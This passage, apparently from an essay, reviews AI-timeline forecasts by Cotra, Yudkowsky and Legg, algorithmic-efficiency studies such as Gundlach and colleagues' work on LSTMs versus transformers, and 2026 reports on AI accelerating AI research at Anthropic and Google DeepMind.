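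Cotra has continued to underestimate AI capabilities. She now works at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. In January 2026 the best model on this measure succeeded about half the time at tasks of around five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median forecast for the end of the year as 24 hours. By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, although the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long.

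### Yudkowsky's expectations

Yudkowsky gave no date for AGI in 2021, but he did make predictions about some methods. He guessed that a brain-sized GPT would perform "like GPT-4 would, but not much better", which in 2021 meant a modest improvement on GPT-3.

Models have since gone far beyond that. Genewein and colleagues list an AI system that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and another that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. Alexander adds that the scaling laws, which predict how a model's error falls as compute grows, have mostly held. In Yudkowsky's defence, besides enlarging GPT-3, developers trained models to reason at length before answering, which one estimate equates to a tenfold increase in training compute. That makes it harder to say how far the 2021 design would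 have got by itself, but its error showed no sign of levelling off where he expected.

Yudkowsky also doubted mixture-of-experts, a design that divides a network into parts and uses only some of them for each input. He said he mostly did not expect it to go anywhere, and that he would not have drawn attention to it if he had thought it promising. The largest models now normally use it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it reduces the compute needed by about a factor of two. Yudkowsky was wrong about the technique, but a single saving of that size would not have moved Cotra's date by much.

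Yudkowsky's larger claim was that new methods would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander sees no change by 2026 big enough to count. The nearest candidate is the move in about 2024 to models that use more compute on each answer, and he doubts that it explains much of Cotra's error. But Yudkowsky also wrote that if AGI came as early as 2025, it might use methods that some researchers already knew, in which case Cotra's model would have failed somewhere else. He guessed, with three question marks, that if gradient descent did lead to AGI, it would do so before about 2040, because something better would replace it after that.

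Alexander calls this reasoning basically right, since it implied that Cotra's dates were too late whichever way things went. That is fair about the direction of her error. But Yudkowsky risked little by making an argument that covered both cases, and he did badly on his riskier claims about GPT and mixture-of-experts.

One of his objections to Cotra has held up better. Besides the example of Go, he pointed out that Cotra's rate of progress implied that 2017 methods, without the transformer, could match the 2019 model GPT-2 using about twice as much compute, which he did not believe. Gundlach and colleagues have since compared transformers with the older LSTMs, and they estimate that at 2017 compute levels an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute for the same performance. Earlier studies put the factor between 20 and 60, also far above two.

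### Separating hardware from methods

One study estimated that training a language model became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues later removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change from LSTMs to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although the separate reductions multiply to 21.7. Published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of dividing up text raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

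Most of the answer lies in scale. When they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a higher one. Suppose that the old method's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−α), where C is compute, and the new method's falls in proportion to C^(−β), with β larger than α. To match an old model trained with compute C, the new method needs an amount proportional to C^(α/β). The saving is therefore

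saving ∝ C^(1 − α/β),

which rises with C even if nobody discovers anything further.

Extended to the budgets of 2023, about 10^22 operations, this advantage reaches a factor of 352. In 2022, researchers showed that developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of text they used, and that the two should grow in step. This second discovery saves another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Everything else in the analysis contributes a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The two discoveries account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

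These figures are extrapolated a long way from experiments whose largest network had 29 million parameters, so a small error in either exponent would change the result greatly. The total is also a factor of 6.5 below the earlier estimate. Better data may explain part of the difference, but Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data.

Christiano's comparison of old and new chess programs showed a similar dependence on the level of play. He used Fritz, the 1995 champion, and Stockfish 8. Later versions of Stockfish use a trained neural network, which would have mixed the compute spent on development with the compute spent during play. In the same discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the commenter Charlie Steiner fitted a rough formula to the results:

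playing strength = log(log(compute)) + t,

where t is time and stands for better software. If compute grows exponentially, log(compute) is proportional to t, and with the constants left out, strength becomes log t + t. It then rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The first term comes from hardware and shrinks, while the second comes from software and stays the same, so hardware matters more at first and software later. Steiner judged the fit by eye and warned that other problems may behave differently.

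Genewein and colleagues describe the gains in AI training differently. They credit many small improvements more than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. They report that algorithmic efficiency rises between threefold and sixfold a year, and use the lower figure to estimate the growth of effective compute:

1.5 (cheaper hardware) × 2.5 (more investment) × 3 (better algorithms) = 11.25,

which they round down to 10. If this lasted until 2030 it would multiply effective compute by about 1,000, and a full decade of it would give a factor of ten billion. One of the studies they cite for the threefold rate is Hernandez and Brown's, which found only 1.7-fold a year, so the higher rate must come from the more recent work.

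The rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Cotra's model needs a rate measured against the methods of 2020, which already included the transformer. A threefold rate that relies heavily on comparisons with older designs may therefore be too high for the model, in which case Crox's corrected date of 2030 is too early. However, the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues stops in 2023, so it leaves out the gains from training models to reason.

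If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the progress that forecasters attributed to growing knowledge came from growing compute, which made two discoveries more valuable every year. Yudkowsky argues that we can graph hardware but not knowledge, and this result makes the two harder to separate. That helps forecasters as long as compute keeps growing. If it stopped, measured algorithmic progress might slow down too, whereas in Cotra's model algorithms can keep improving for years regardless of spending. Discovery may also require large budgets, because a method that is better only at large scale can look useless in a small experiment.

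### Is AI now supplying the missing knowledge?

The rates given so far come mostly from years in which people did the research. The best evidence that this is changing is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the AI company Anthropic gave METR access to its internal records. As Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks studying data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

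Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR adds that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule out a single jump in 2026 with otherwise steady progress, although someone who looked only at public models could see that pattern.

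Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. If growing compute and better methods each contribute one unit of progress a year, and compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three to double the total to four. If progress in methods also grows with the square root of labour times the compute available for experiments, tripling that progress with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for this labour multiple is four to nine, which she raises to about ten because faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

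Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, though self-reports are a poor check on figures of this size. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than hiring ten times as many people. Her result depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If experiments matter more than labour, the same doubling would imply an even larger gain in labour.

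Forecasters responded by sharply shortening their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that an AI researcher that a company would prefer to the best human team will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, even the group member with the shortest timelines had given this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

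Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He agrees that full automation of AI research looks closer, but treats whether progress would then keep accelerating as a separate question. Some economists had argued that extra labour would hardly help unless compute for experiments grew faster too. A doubling without faster compute growth rules out the strongest form of that view. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute could still slow research later, especially if important algorithms work only at scales that nobody has tried, as the results on LSTMs and transformers suggest. METR, however, found no bottleneck that it expected to prevent further acceleration over the next year.

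Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company attributed an unusually strong new model to more compute and investment. At the end of November, however, the laboratory's new head credited its recovery to recursive self-improvement, according to DeepTech's article on Google's Gemini models, *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?", 2026).

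Unlike the later remark, the October report gave measurements, so it is better evidence about the period it covered. Both could still be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep a steady pace. The two companies may also differ in how they use AI or how they measure progress.

These findings weaken Yudkowsky's fourth premise, that nobody can graph how the relevant knowledge grows. If AI does a large share of the research, compute produces knowledge more directly than when it only let human researchers run more experiments. This does not necessarily make dates easier to predict, because a small error in estimating the strength of this feedback grows quickly. METR's estimate also covers mainly tasks with clear answers, so it may be weak evidence about insights as big as the transformer.

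### Forecasts by researchers who worked on AIXI

Shane Legg, who studied under Hutter and later co-founded DeepMind, has kept nearly the same forecast for over a decade. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving it unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AGI and 2028 as the mean. In November 2026, according to Digg, he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 per cent, provisionally 65 per cent. By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, a lower standard than matching the best experts.

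Legg based his forecast on growth in computing power and data, not on AIXI. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he traced it to reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in about 2001. The book persuaded him that both would grow exponentially for decades, which would make algorithms that can use more of them increasingly valuable. Yudkowsky attacked this kind of argument from hardware, but so far Legg's has done better than most. Legg did not need to know which algorithm would succeed, only that researchers would find one that could use the extra compute.

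Hutter and Wyeth, along with Legg and Orseau, are among the co-authors of *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.), which states more vaguely that AGI may come within reach "perhaps within the next decade or less". It bases this on the growth rates of hardware, investment and algorithms, and on the recent achievements of trained models. The co-authors' individual views may differ from the joint report.

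Genewein and colleagues credit Solomonoff with the first discussion, in 1985, of AI research that speeds itself up until growth becomes hyperbolic. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity instead of staying constant as it does in exponential growth, so in theory the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. Genewein and colleagues expect physical and practical limits to take effect long before then.

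Genewein and colleagues use AIXI in their report to mark the far end of the scale of intelligence, beyond any system that anyone could build. They do not use it to estimate when machines will reach the human level. They think that rapid progress could continue until at least the end of the decade, but that current methods could equally well reach their limits by then. AIXI's equation gives no way to tell which will happen.
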